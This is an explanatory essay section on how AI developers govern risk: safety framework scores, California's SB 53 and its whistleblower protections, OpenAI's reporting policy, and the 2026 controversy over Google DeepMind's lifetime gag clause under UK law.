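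### What AI developers have promised

AI companies use documents usually called safety frameworks to describe how they intend to manage severe dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

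The governance results are the most relevant here because they cover the posts that can refuse a launch without losing a bonus over it. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, and it scored 75 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Both roles are well tested, and a company could copy them from a bank. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20.

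The scores should be read with some care because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for better risk management, and they marked the companies against a standard that SaferAI itself had proposed. They also graded only documents, and they acknowledge as a limitation that a company may do more or less than its framework commits it to.

Their point about vague wording is harder to dismiss because anyone can check it. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. This affects which actions can count as unauthorised. An employee who continues a dangerous test has broken a rule if the framework requires a pause, but if it only requires someone to consider a pause as appropriate, she and her managers probably haven't broken one.

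This wording has mattered more since California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but may also lead them to commit to less. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation even before the fines existed.

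### Protecting people who report

A company can't correct a bad incentive if everyone is afraid to mention it. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analyzed records from American companies' internal reporting systems and found that companies whose staff used these systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, but it is evidence against treating a low number of reports as a good sign.

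SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report internally and keep the person informed of what happens. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so the engineer in the invented case would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. It also covers only reports to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. Reports to an outside evaluator such as METR are not protected, which matters for anyone in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

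OpenAI's rules make a similar distinction. A policy published in January (OpenAI, 2026) bans retaliation against staff who raise concerns, including about AI safety, and describes an anonymous reporting line open since April 2024. It still bans revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. This division is sensible on paper, but a useful warning about a model often includes details of how the model works, so an employee has to judge in advance whether the company will treat the warning as a legitimate concern or a breach of trade secrecy.

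On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left, published the clause the same day and objected that it had no exemption for whistleblowing. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, in International Business Times UK, reports that dozens of staff then joined an internal discussion.

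British law already limits such clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which is one the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a danger to health and safety or another listed failure. So the clause could not lawfully have stopped a DeepMind researcher from properly reporting a dangerous model. It might still have covered the opinion that Google was moving too fast, because that criticism doesn't obviously reveal any of those failures.

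A void clause can also deter someone who has not consulted a lawyer. One employee told the Washington Post that they doubted the clause was enforceable and thought that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). The employee was guessing at Google's motive, and companies often reuse old contract terms without thinking about them. Google pointed out that staff could raise concerns internally with senior leaders.

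On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. By 3 November Google had dropped the post-employment restriction for new recruits. It did not change existing contracts or say whether it would. Employees who signed the clause and want to speak after leaving must therefore rely on an internal assurance that a later executive could withdraw.
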